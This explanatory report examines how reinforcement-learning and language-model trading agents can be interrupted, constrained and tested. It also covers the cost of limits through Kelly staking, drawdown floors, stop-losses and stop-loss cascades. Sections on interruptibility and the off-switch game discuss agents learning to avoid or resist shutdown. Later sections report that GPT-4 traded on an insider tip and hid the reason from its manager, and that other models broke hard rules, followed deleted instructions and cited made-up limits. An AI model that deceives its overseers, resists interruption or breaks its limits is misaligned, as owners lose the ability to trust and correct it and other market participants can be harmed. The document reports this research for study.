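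Suppose an agent can buy a quiet share, which earns 5, or a volatile one, which earns 10 if the agent holds it. Half the time, a supervisor interrupts and forces the agent to sell the volatile share at a loss of 4. If future rewards are not discounted, Q-learning values the volatile share at 10, because holding is the best next action. Sarsa values it at 3, the average of 10 and −4, so it learns to buy the quiet share and avoid the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too: after an interruption, it updates its table with an action drawn from its ordinary policy instead of the forced one.

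Safe interruptibility isn't always what an owner wants. The Q-learning agent keeps buying the volatile share and earns only 3 on average, when it could have earned 5. If the forced sales are a permanent risk limit, the agent should plan around them, as Sarsa does. Safe interruptibility makes more sense for rare emergencies and for interventions that will end after training.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, which the agent should prepare for and not resist. The close of an exchange each evening is one example. An agent that learned as if the market never closed could easily end the day holding a position it can't sell until morning.

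### Which conditions fail in a market

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and rewards that stay within fixed bounds. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random choices become rarer and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

The button also can't work every time at first, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring. In one permitted schedule, the probability that the agent obeys is

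$\theta = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration. A trading firm would probably not accept an emergency stop that fails one time in ten, even if this helps the agent learn.

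Several of the proof's other conditions fail in a real market. A bankrupt account can't return to its earlier state, and an agent can't visit a financial crisis infinitely often. Other traders also change their behaviour, so the value of an action in a given situation changes over time. The proof is for agents that use tables, while most of the agents described so far use neural networks.

The learning method may not be safely interruptible either. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Cheridito and Weiss's selling agent learns this way. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all such methods could easily be modified.

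A firm can avoid much of this difficulty by training the agent without interruptions, freezing its policy and then adding the button, because interruptions can't bias learning that has finished. The theorem therefore matters most for agents that keep learning while they trade, but these are also the agents for which a changing market most clearly breaks the theorem's conditions.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run such an agent. The result counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that a practical trading agent will accept being shut down.

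### When several agents are learning

An interruption can also affect what other agents learn. Suppose agent A usually supplies many of the bids in an order book, and a supervisor halts it whenever prices fall quickly. During the halt, agent B sells at worse prices, so it learns to sell less in those conditions, although nobody has interrupted B. An agent that profits from A's absence could learn to cause the price falls that trigger the halt.

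El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the theory to this case in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They require that interruptions neither stop the agents from exploring nor change how each agent updates its estimates after a given situation and set of actions. They found conditions that achieve this when each agent can observe all the others' actions. The same conditions are not enough when each agent sees only its own actions, because it can't tell whether a worse result came from its own choice or from the interruption of another agent.

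One proposed solution is to discard the experience from any step in which someone interrupted an agent. Every agent would then need to know when an interruption had happened, but rival trading firms don't normally tell each other when they halt a program. Even if firms shared this information, many of the discarded steps would come from turbulent periods, when an agent most needs experience.

### The off-switch game

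Safe interruptibility aims to make an agent indifferent to being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it.

In the game, an agent is considering an action worth $u$ to a person, but it doesn't know $u$. It can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. If the person knows $u$ and allows the action only when $u$ is positive, the three choices are worth

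$E[u], \quad 0, \quad E[\max(u, 0)]$

Waiting is never worse than the other two, because the person blocks the harmful actions and allows the good ones. Suppose a trade is worth either +10 or −10 to the owner. The value of each choice depends on how sure the agent is that the trade is good, and on how often the owner makes the wrong decision:

| Choice | Agent 60% sure | Agent 95% sure | Agent certain |
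|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Wait for an owner who is always right | 6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Wait for an owner who is wrong one time in ten | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |

If the owner sometimes makes mistakes, the agent that is 60% sure should wait, but the agent that is 95% sure should act immediately.

An agent trained only on profit has no uncertainty about its objective, but it may be uncertain whether a trade will make money. That uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to someone who can predict prices better. If it can already predict the profit well, though, a person who blocks a profitable trade because it would harm the market only lowers its reward.

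One objection to relying on this result is that the agent's uncertainty shrinks with experience. As the agent observes more of the owner's decisions, it moves to the right in the table, and its reason to wait disappears if the owner ever makes mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises another problem. If programmers misspecify the objectives that the agent considers possible, the agent may be confident but wrong and have no incentive to accept shutdown.

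The game also assumes that the person has time to judge the action. Nobody can review thousands of orders a second, and a profitable price may disappear while the agent waits. Finally, the person at the switch may not represent everyone affected. A trader whose bonus depends on profit might approve a trade that is worth 10 to the firm and costs other people 50.

### Do language-model agents follow written limits?

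In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent in a simulated firm whose management disapproved of insider trading. The agent received messages about the firm's poor results, had trouble finding good trades and then got an inside tip about a merger. It traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of runs. In about nine out of ten of those runs, it hid the real reason from its manager.

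That model is now several generations old. More recent tests mostly measure everyday rule-following, and the results are mixed.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a language model kept to a limit that cost it profit. The prompt included a rule that GPT-5.6 Luna should hold 30% cash when conditions looked risky. Averaged over six paired runs, the rule lowered the share of the model's money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, its return by 5.6 points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. The share in stocks fell in every pair. In another test, the models could borrow enough to double their positions, but none did.

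Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, ran a longer test with more rules. Five models traded pretend money in live share and cryptocurrency markets for about 30 days, making decisions every four hours. Each had a set of hard rules and a set of softer preferences, with instructions to put the hard rules first. A program checked their decisions and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1:

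| Model | Rule satisfaction score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.847 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 |

GPT-5.4's pass rate on the hard rules alone was 68%, so calling a rule "hard" in a prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. GPT-5.4 gained no obvious advantage from breaking the rules. It returned 5.74% over the month, while DeepSeek V3.2, which followed the rules much better, returned 5.77%. One month is too short to show whether following the rules generally costs money.

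### Breaking a rule by mistake or for profit

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pressure to make a profit leads to more breaches. Each agent starts with $100,000 in a simulated market that includes a 15% price jump on day four and a 15% fall on day seven. The rules vary by version and can forbid short selling, trading outside a price band or selling shares on the day the agent bought them. A program checks every order and rejects those that aren't allowed.

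| Model | Orders rejected | Rejected under a cautious persona | Rejected under an aggressive persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 9.0% | 28.8% |

All three models also had more orders rejected when the prompt asked for maximum profit than when it asked for good risk-adjusted returns within the rules. However, the price paths differed between these groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that the instruction caused the increase. Some orders were rejected for practical reasons, such as a lack of cash, and the prompt left out some of the information needed to check an order. GPT-6 Astra's rate was low partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions.

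Many of these breaches look more like mistakes than attempts to cheat, because a rejected order earns nothing. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, well outside the 10% band. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. An agent can recall a rule and still fail to apply it to an order, so its explanation is poor evidence that it has stayed within its limits.

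The explanation can also mislead a reviewer. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to judge other agents' orders, it approved more of the forbidden ones if it also saw the agents' reasoning. It made this error less often when told to check the order explicitly. A firm that uses one language model to supervise another should therefore have the supervising model check the order before it reads the explanation.

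### Trials with real money

DX Research Group ran a larger trial for 21 days in February and March 2026. Customers put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent built on the same language model traded each account. Customers controlled the agents with written strategies and sliders for settings such as risk and trading activity. The sliders only changed the prompt, while separate software enforced a maximum trade size and some other limits (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*).

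The agents partly followed the sliders even when their written strategies conflicted with them. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent strategies traded at 3.95% of their opportunities, compared with 1.51% for other agents. On the group's newer platform, the written strategy often overrode the slider completely. An owner who sets a limit in one place and a profit goal in another can't assume that the agent will keep to the limit.

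Specific numbers worked better than warnings on the newer platform, where most of the money was pretend. When owners named a level of leverage, the agents followed it closely. But agents that calculated how far they were from a forced closure didn't take smaller positions, and 5.8% of their positions were forcibly closed, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't state the distance. Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to make this calculation when they were already trading aggressively, so it probably didn't cause the extra losses.

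Deleting an instruction did not always stop an agent from following it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents can also invent limits. In tests before the real-money launch, they cited made-up rules in 57% of their decisions to sell. The researchers cut this to 3% by removing legal-sounding language from the prompt and stating that past decisions did not set a precedent.

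The group studied its own product, which is a reason for caution, although it did report that the agents on its newer platform lost money overall. None of these tests trained a language model on trading profit, which is a more basic limitation. The models were told to make money, but training had not rewarded them for finding trades that break the rules. A model trained on profit could behave worse than these results suggest.

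### Valuing compliance or avoiding detection

Hall wanted tests to show that an agent values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Suppose a forbidden trade earns 20 and the penalty is 100 if someone detects it. An agent that counts only profit and penalties makes the trade when

$20 - 100p > 0$

where $p$ is the probability of detection. It breaks the rule whenever $p$ is below 20%. An agent whose reward falls by 30 for any breach, detected or not, never makes this trade. If every test has perfect monitoring, both agents pass. The difference appears only when detection seems unlikely.

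A tester could give an agent the same forbidden opportunity many times while varying the profit and the apparent chance of detection. Scheurer and colleagues tried this and found that GPT-4 used the inside tip less often when the stated risk of being caught was higher, which suggests that it was responding to that risk. Luo and colleagues tried instructing the agent to seek profit while avoiding detection, but this had no consistent effect on rejections. However, their program checked every order, so the agent had little chance of secretly profiting from a forbidden trade.

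Passing such a test doesn't prove that an agent values compliance. The second agent above would still break the rule for a profit of more than 30, but a test that only offers profits up to 20 would not reveal this. An agent may also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as unusually neat prices. It could then follow the rules in every simulation and break them in the market.

Hall wanted firms to use adversarial methods, which search for the conditions most likely to make an agent fail. A second program could adjust simulated prices, news and orders to make the agent's breaches as large as possible. This could find the tiny input changes that flip a network's output. Hall also wanted firms to use these methods to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. For example, a tester could check whether an agent sells more after a price fall when doing so pushes the price down further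 and lets it buy back more cheaply.

A single breach in testing proves that the agent can break its limit, but a test without a breach is weaker evidence that it won't. Suppose an agent faces 3,000 randomly chosen situations without a breach. The tester can then be 95% confident that the agent breaks the limit in fewer than 0.1% of such situations (the usual statistical bound, $3/3{,}000$). An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still break it nearly ten times a day. Even this bound assumes that the market resembles the test and that the agent doesn't distinguish between them. A targeted search that finds no breach gives no such bound, because its cases aren't a random sample.

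Penalising an agent in training for every breach the search finds can also give false reassurance. The agent may learn to follow the rule in general or just to avoid those particular cases. Keeping some types of test out of training helps to show which it has learned, at least for the types that someone thought to include.

Hall thought testing had to continue after launch, because further training can make an agent forget rules and other agents can change what it learns. He also wanted tests with several agents in the same simulated market. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said recent incidents had further illustrated how difficult it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. A firm that tests its agent alone would miss breaches that become profitable only when a rival's agent responds in a particular way.

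## How much profit does restraint cost?

Limits can lower an agent's profit, but they can also raise it, because an agent can stake too much even when every trade has a positive expected profit. A simple bet shows why. Suppose an agent can bet again and again at even money, winning 60% of the time, and always stakes the same fraction $f$ of what it has. A win multiplies its money by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Taking logarithms turns this repeated multiplication into addition, so the average growth per bet is

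$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$

The growth is highest where $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. The rule of staking the fraction that maximises this growth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who proposed it in 1956. For an even-money bet, the Kelly fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

Here is what happens to a starting sum of 1:

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Money after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible results of 100 bets |
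|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | ruin after the first loss | 0 | 83 million |

An agent that stakes 40% of its money on each bet typically loses money, even though it has an edge on every bet. One win and one loss multiply its money by $1.4 \times 0.6$, a fall of 16%, and its wins don't outnumber its losses by quite enough to make up for this. At a 20% stake, the same pair reduces its money by only 4%.

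The last column shows why the choice of reward matters. An agent trained to maximise its average final wealth would stake everything each time and would almost certainly end with nothing. An agent rewarded with the logarithm of its wealth would learn to stake 20%. Petre-Luca trained his pairs-trading agents on a reward of this kind, in which a total loss scores minus infinity.

The cost of restraint also depends on whether it is measured by the typical result or the average. Cutting the stake from 20% to 10% lowers the typical result by 40% and the average by 86%. Ziemba (2016) notes that the Kelly criterion maximises the median result, but the economist Paul Samuelson long criticised it as a general guide to investing. An owner who cares about the average, or who dislikes losses more than logarithmic utility implies, would choose a different stake.

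### Half the stake, three quarters of the growth

Prices move in small steps, so investors use a continuous version of the formula. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, derives it for an asset with average return $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If cash earns nothing, growth is

$g = fm - \tfrac{1}{2}f^2s^2$

The second term is the growth lost to volatility. Volatility reduces growth because recovering from a 10% fall takes a rise of more than 10%. This loss quadruples when the stake doubles. Growth is highest when the stake is $f^* = m/s^2$. An agent that stakes $c$ times this amount gets $c(2-c)$ times the maximum growth, so an agent that stakes half of it gets $0.5 \times 1.5$, or three quarters, of the maximum.

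The chance of ever falling to a fraction $x$ of the starting capital takes one more step. Let $v$ be the variance of log wealth per unit of time and let $\theta = 2g/v$. If wealth $W$ starts at 1, the average of $W^{-\theta}$ stays at 1, because growth pulls it down exactly as fast as volatility pushes it up. In the end, either wealth falls to $x$, where this quantity equals $x^{-\theta}$, or wealth grows without limit and the quantity goes to zero. So the probability $P$ of the fall satisfies $P \times x^{-\theta} = 1$, and

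$P = x^{\theta} = x^{2/c - 1}$

Betting half the Kelly stake instead of the full stake lowers the chance of ever losing half the capital from 1/2 to (1/2)³, or 1/8.

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half the starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% |
| 2 | 0% | certain |

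An agent that bets 1.5 times the Kelly size, the bet size that maximises long-run growth, grows no faster than one that bets half the Kelly size, but is six times as likely to lose half its money. Any limit that brings its bets back towards the Kelly size therefore reduces its risk without slowing its growth.

The formula assumes that prices never jump and that the agent can adjust its position at every moment without cost. Thorp applied it to shares in Berkshire Hathaway and got a Kelly stake of 6.2 times the investor's own money, which he called inadvisable. In October 1987 the S&P 500 fell 23% in a day, and a fall of that size at 6.2 times leverage would cost 143% of the investor's money.

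### The price of a guaranteed floor

Staking half of Kelly makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't rule it out. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) studies an investor whose wealth $W$ must never fall below a set fraction $\alpha$ of its highest level so far, $M$. For a standard class of risk preferences, the best policy is to hold risky assets in proportion to the surplus, $W - \alpha M$.

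Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012), in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, worked out the version that grows fastest in the long run. The investor puts a share $(W - \alpha M)/W$ of the account into the fund that an unconstrained Kelly investor would hold, and keeps the rest in cash. With a floor at 80% of a peak of 100, the shares are:

| Account value | Surplus above the floor | Share in the Kelly fund |
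|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 15 | 16% |
| 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 85 | 5 | 6% |
| 80 | 0 | 0% |

The account falls to 90 only when the fund has halved. But over the long run the account grows at only 20% of the Kelly fund's rate, or $1 - \alpha$ of it in general, measured in excess of what cash earns. This is because only 20% of the account is in the fund whenever the fund sets a new record, so a 1% rise in the fund's record lifts the account's record by about 0.2%. Between records, the account loses and regains money along the same path, so only new records add to long-run growth. If the fund grows a hundredfold, the account grows about two and a half times.

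A floor at half the peak is comparable to the fixed half stake because both investors have half their money in the fund when it sets a record. The fixed stake keeps 75% of the growth and the floor keeps 50%. The investor with the floor gives up the difference in return for a guarantee against losing more than half from any peak, which will sooner or later happen to an investor with a fixed stake.

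The guarantee depends on continuous trading. With Thorp's leverage for Berkshire, the investor with an 80% floor would hold shares worth 6.2 times the surplus of 20, or about 124. If the shares fell 23% before the investor could sell, the account would drop to about 71, well below the floor of 80. The growth result also depends on continuous trading. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) shows that the strategy no longer grows fastest when the investor can trade only at fixed intervals, as is the case for every real program.

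*Objective Driven Portfolio Construction Using Reinforcement Learning* measured the trade-off between return and drawdown by training a portfolio agent with different weights on its maximum drawdown. Return rose with drawdown, but by less and less as drawdowns grew. An agent that takes large drawdowns can therefore make the first reductions with little loss of return, but each further reduction loses more.

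### When does a stop-loss lose money?

Unlike these rules, a stop-loss leaves the position alone until it triggers. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, analysed a rule that adds up a portfolio's returns over a recent window. If the total is below a set loss, the rule moves all the money into a safe asset, and it moves the money back after a single period with a good enough return. They measure the effect on average return as

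$\Delta = p\,(r_f - E[r \mid \text{out}])$

Here $p$ is the share of time spent out of the portfolio, $r_f$ is the safe return, and $E[r \mid \text{out}]$ is the portfolio's average return during that time.

If prices follow a random walk, past returns don't help predict future ones, so the portfolio's average return is the same whether the investor is in or out of the market. If that average is 5 percentage points a year above the safe return and the stopping rule keeps the investor out 20% of the time, the rule costs an average of 1 point a year. It can't raise the expected return, because a loss doesn't make another loss more likely.

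The rule reduces volatility, but holding a smaller position reduces it more for the same loss of return. If the portfolio's standard deviation is 20%, Kaminski and Lo's formula gives about 18% with the stop. An investor who always keeps 20% of the money in the safe asset gives up the same 1 point of return and has a standard deviation of 16%. If prices follow a random walk, an owner who wants less risk should therefore shrink the position instead of using the stop.

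Trends can reverse this result. If successive returns have a positive correlation $\rho$, losses tend to continue, and the investor avoids some of them by leaving. Kaminski and Lo show that a reasonable stop raises the average return if $\rho$ is at least as large as the portfolio's Sharpe ratio over the same period. This is a demanding condition. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a monthly one of about 0.29, so its monthly returns would need a correlation of at least 0.29. A strategy with a higher Sharpe ratio needs stronger trends to justify a stop. If prices tend to bounce back, a stop does even worse than in a random walk.

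A stop can also help if the market switches between good and bad periods. Kaminski and Lo fitted such a model to US share futures and estimated average annual returns of 22.3% in the good state and −39.0% in the bad one. Assume the safe asset earns 1.2%, the average for the bond futures in their data. The stop then pays if at least

$\frac{22.3 - 1.2}{22.3 + 39.0} \approx 34\%$

of the time spent out falls in the bad state. The overall average return of 7.3% implies that the market was in the bad state about a quarter of the time, so the stop has to do only somewhat better than chance.

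They then tested many versions on daily prices from January 1993 to November 2011, moving from share futures into US government bond futures after a loss. Stops with windows of days or weeks mostly lowered returns, while some with windows of months raised them. In one monthly version, the annual return rose by 1.5 percentage points and volatility fell by 5 points. This is evidence that stops can raise returns, but it comes from one share market over 19 years, and some of the many versions would probably have done well by luck. The results also exclude trading costs.

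Later tests included those costs. ACFR's *Using Trailing Stop-Loss Rules to Reduce Risk*, from a finance research centre in Auckland, examines stops whose trigger rises with the price. Tight stops traded often and did so during market falls, when trading costs more. Looser ones, set 10% to 20% below the peak, still reduced downside risk after costs. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2016) reviewed a test, using data from 1926 to 2013, of a 10% stop on US momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers. It concluded that stops can help with drawdowns but that the extra trading reduces performance. According to AdvisorAnalyst's *Stop the Losses* (2025), Lo and Remorov found in 2017 that a stop's effect depends on how the asset's returns behave. An agent's owner therefore can't assume that a stop will work as well as it did in someone else's strategy.

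### Binding limits, false alarms and trading costs

These tests report one figure for the total effect, but restraint costs money in three ways, and each has a different remedy.

A limit costs profit whenever it binds, meaning that the agent would trade more without it. The owner can remove this cost only by loosening the limit, not by improving the agent's forecasts. The shadow price measures how much profit a slight loosening would add.

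A false alarm costs the profit the agent would have made while halted. In a 2008 study summarised by CXO Advisory, Detko, Ma and Morita found that stop-losses tended to reduce volatility, but that locking in losses that would have reversed tended to offset the benefit of avoiding further losses. A better test for failure and a shorter halt both reduce the cost of false alarms.

Exit and re-entry cost money even if the price ends up where it started. In the order book from the start of the report, selling 1,000 shares brings in £9,977, and buying 1,000 back from the waiting sellers costs £10,034.50. The round trip therefore costs £57.50, or £137.50 if the book is half as deep on both sides. Stops tend to go off when the book is thin, so an average trading cost will understate what they cost.

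The alarm that adds up profit shortfalls, described under stopping rules, shows how the costs of false alarms and trading combine. Suppose the agent earns 10 a day, each false alarm halts it for 20 days, and getting out and back in costs 50:

| Alarm level | Trading days between false alarms | Profit lost to halts | Profit lost to exit and re-entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 120 | 14% | 4% | 18% |
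| 40 | about 340 | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| 50 | about 930 | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Whether 7% is too much depends on how often the strategy really fails. Suppose a failed strategy loses 10 a day and the owner would take 60 days to notice without an alarm. If the alarm at level 40 detects the failure in about three days, it saves about 570 per failure. A false alarm costs 250 and occurs roughly once every 360 days, including the halt. The alarm therefore pays for itself if the strategy fails more often than about once in three years.

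A firm can estimate how much profit restraint costs its own agent by running an unrestrained copy with simulated money and recording the trades it would have made. The comparison will exaggerate the cost, because simulated trades don't move prices and don't require a real buyer in a crash.

### Limits that pay for themselves

Restraint raises realised profit when the agent would otherwise stake more than is good for its account. The clearest case is ruin, because an account that loses everything has nothing left to stake on later good trades. A limit that prevents ruin can therefore be worth far more than the profit it costs in ordinary months.

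Overconfidence is more common. Suppose a backtest suggests that a bet wins 60% of the time, but half of the apparent edge came from luck and the true figure is 55%. The growth per bet is then:

| Stake | If the true chance is 60% | If the true chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0201 | −0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0150 | 0.0050 |

If the two cases are equally likely, average growth is 0.0100 per bet with either stake. Halving the stake therefore greatly reduces the risk without lowering average growth.

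Thorp expected traders to overestimate their edge in the stock market more often than they underestimated it, partly because of the luck in backtests described earlier and partly because a system that works attracts money that erodes its profits. Training an agent has the same weakness as searching through backtests, because it selects whatever policy scored best on the data. When Thorp helped to test a sports betting system in 1994, he and his partner deliberately kept their estimates low. They made $123,000 in 101 days from a bankroll of $50,000. Their model had predicted roughly $89,000, but with only one run of bets, the difference could be due to either their caution or luck.

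This argument doesn't extend to limits that protect only other people. A cap on leverage can raise the owner's profit by preventing losses to the owner's account, but a rule against widening the spread for the next trader prevents a loss to that trader. If the agent has judged its own costs correctly, such a rule can only remove trades that would have made money. The first small cutback costs the owner almost nothing, as in the volume example, but the owner gains nothing from it.

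Some harm to others also reduces the firm's own profit. Hall noted that trading firms worry about many of the same problems as regulators, because an erratic program also performs badly. A very large firm may also own assets that would lose value in a crash its agent helped cause. But these reasons justify restraint only up to the firm's own share of the damage. If the firm bears a tenth of the losses from a crash, its profit doesn't reflect the rest.

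### Can a firm afford to hold back alone?

Even a limit that costs little profit may be hard to keep if rivals don't have it. Hall expected money to flow from human traders to agents that outperformed them, and a restrained firm could similarly lose its funding to an unrestrained one. The winners would then have more money to trade with, which would continue the process.

Suppose two firms start with equal capital. One earns 12% a year, and the other follows a market stability limit and earns 9%. If both reinvest everything, the restrained firm has 37% of their combined capital after 20 years. If its investors also move 5% of its money to the rival at the end of each year, its share after 20 years is only 12%, so the withdrawals reduce its share more than the lower return does.

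Hall's main example was the race to trade on economic news, which machines won because they were faster, not because they accepted fewer limits. The example supports the claim that capital goes to traders who get results, but it doesn't show that recklessness attracts capital.

Thorp shows that in the long run a Kelly investor's wealth outgrows that of anyone using an essentially different strategy by an unlimited multiple, even if the other investor stakes more. Competition should therefore eventually eliminate agents that overbet. MacLean, Thorp and colleagues (2011), in *Medium Term Simulations of The Full Kelly and Fractional Kelly Investment Strategies*, likewise found that staking at or near full Kelly was much better over longer horizons.

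The Kelly agent can take a long time to pull ahead. With the 60% bet, an agent that stakes 40% has a 38% chance of being ahead of the Kelly agent after ten bets, and still about a 13% chance after 100. If there are many such agents, one of them will probably have the best record over a short period, and investors who chase last year's winner would fund agents that are likely to fail later. The effect of modest caution is also hard to detect, since the Kelly agent has only about a 70% chance of beating the half-Kelly agent after 100 bets.

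One reply to the competition argument is that investors will accept lower returns for smaller drawdowns. Kardaras and colleagues note that a large drawdown can drive capital out of a fund, and that US rules require managers of futures funds to report their worst fall from a peak. A fund that earns 9% with shallow losses may therefore keep its investors while one that earns 12% loses its investors in a bad year. This is a good defence of a drawdown limit because the investors who give up returns also benefit from the limit.

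A market stability limit is hard to justify by its benefit to the firm's own investors. They get a lower return and no smaller drawdown, since the benefit goes to other people in the market. Some clients, such as pension funds that hold the whole market, might gain enough from stability to accept this, but each would gain almost as much if a different firm's clients accepted the lower return instead.

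The other reply is that a common rule binds rivals too. In the two-agent version of the volume example, an agent that alone keeps to 2.5 units earns 9.4, but if a rule holds both agents to 2.5 units, each earns 12.5, more than without any limit. So a limit that lowers profit for a firm that follows it alone can raise profits for both firms if both must follow it. But 2.5 units each is also the cartel outcome, so firms might lobby for a limit that keeps prices inaccurate. A regulator would have to base the limit on the harm it prevents, not on what the industry prefers.

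Training agents on the regulatory rule book, as Hall proposed, could be one such common rule. He wasn't sure that regulators or trading venues needed to require it, since managers already answer for what their algorithms do, and he expected each firm to need its own way of building in the rules. Two firms under the same rule could therefore restrain their agents quite differently, and the firm with the looser interpretation would have the advantage. The rule also has to cover every place where the same trade is possible. If a rival can buy its extra units on an exchange without the limit, the firm that complies is again the only one holding back.

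## Can limits that protect one agent make the whole market less stable?

Limits that protect one agent can make the whole market less stable if they make agents sell after a price fall and many agents reach them at about the same time. Each sale lowers the price further, which can push other agents past their limits. A rule that binds every firm would stop reckless firms from gaining an advantage, but it could also give every agent the same reason to sell on the same day.

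Suppose 100 agents hold shares in the same company. Each has a stop-loss that sells its whole holding once the price has fallen by a set percentage. These stops are spread evenly between 1% and 11%, ten per percentage point, and each forced sale lowers the price by another 0.08%.

Bad news now lowers the price by 2%. Ten agents sell, which takes the fall to 2.8%. Eight more then sell, which takes it to 3.44%. Each round of selling is 0.8 times the size of the one before, so the cascade fades. Without rounding to whole agents, the final fall $x$ solves

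$x = 2 + 0.08 \times 10(x - 1)$

and comes to 6%. Fifty agents have sold, and their sales account for 4 of the 6 points.

If the same 100 stops are spread evenly between 1% and 6%, there are 20 per percentage point. The same bad news makes 20 agents sell, which takes the fall to 3.6%. Another 32 then sell, which takes it to 6.16%, past the last stop. The remaining 48 agents sell and the price ends 10% down. The average stop is tighter than before, so each owner appears better protected, but an agent with a stop at 6% may sell at close to 10% below the starting price.

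### When a cascade runs away

Let $n$ be the number of stops per percentage point and $\lambda$ the fall that each sale causes. An extra fall of one point sets off $n$ sales, which lower the price by another $k = n\lambda$ points. If the shock $s$ is larger than the first stop at 1%, the final fall is

$x = 1 + \frac{s - 1}{1 - k}$

as long as $k$ is below 1 and some stops remain. If $k$ is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the last, and the cascade ends only when the stops run out. With a price impact of 0.08% per sale, this happens at 12.5 stops per percentage point.

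| Shock | Final fall, stops from 1% to 11% | Final fall, stops from 1% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1.1% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 3% | 11% | 11% |

The two markets look identical until a shock exceeds 1%, so a calm period isn't evidence that the stops are far enough apart. Spreading the stops doesn't help if a shock is large enough to reach all of them.

Closely spaced stops would also benefit an agent like Hall's Flo, which profits from other people's selling. It could sell borrowed shares, push the price to just over 1% below where it started, and buy the shares back after the cascade at about 9% below the starting price.

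Some limits make agents sell gradually as prices fall. The leveraged fund from earlier holds £50,000 of shares with £10,000 of its own money. If its owner wants to keep leverage at five, a 1% fall leaves the fund with £9,500 of its own money, so it can hold only £47,500 of shares. Its shares are now worth £49,500, so it has to sell £2,000, or about 4% of its holding. If selling 1% of all the shares in the market lowered the price by 2%, then once funds like this owned 12.5% of the market, each fall would force enough selling to cause another at least as large.

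*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, derives the same kind of critical share, but the result depends on the assumption that doubling sales doubles the fall in price. In Kohli's main simulations, price impact grows only with the square root of the amount sold, so doubling sales increases the fall by about 41%. Cascades then slow down as they grow, and Kohli found no runaway cascades at any market share within the range he treats as realistic.

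### What if the agents pause instead?

If all 100 agents stop sending orders instead of selling, they don't add to the 2% fall, but their owners keep the risk of the positions they still hold.

This works only if the agents that pause weren't also buying. Suppose half of the 100 agents sell at their stops, which lie evenly between 1% and 11%, and the other half pause as soon as the bad news arrives. If the pausing agents supplied no bids before the news, the price falls by about 2.7%. If they supplied half of all bids, each sale now moves the price twice as far, by 0.16%, and the fall is 6% again, even though only 25 agents sell. If they supplied 60% or more, the price keeps falling until all 50 agents with stops have sold. Many automated traders withdrew during the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

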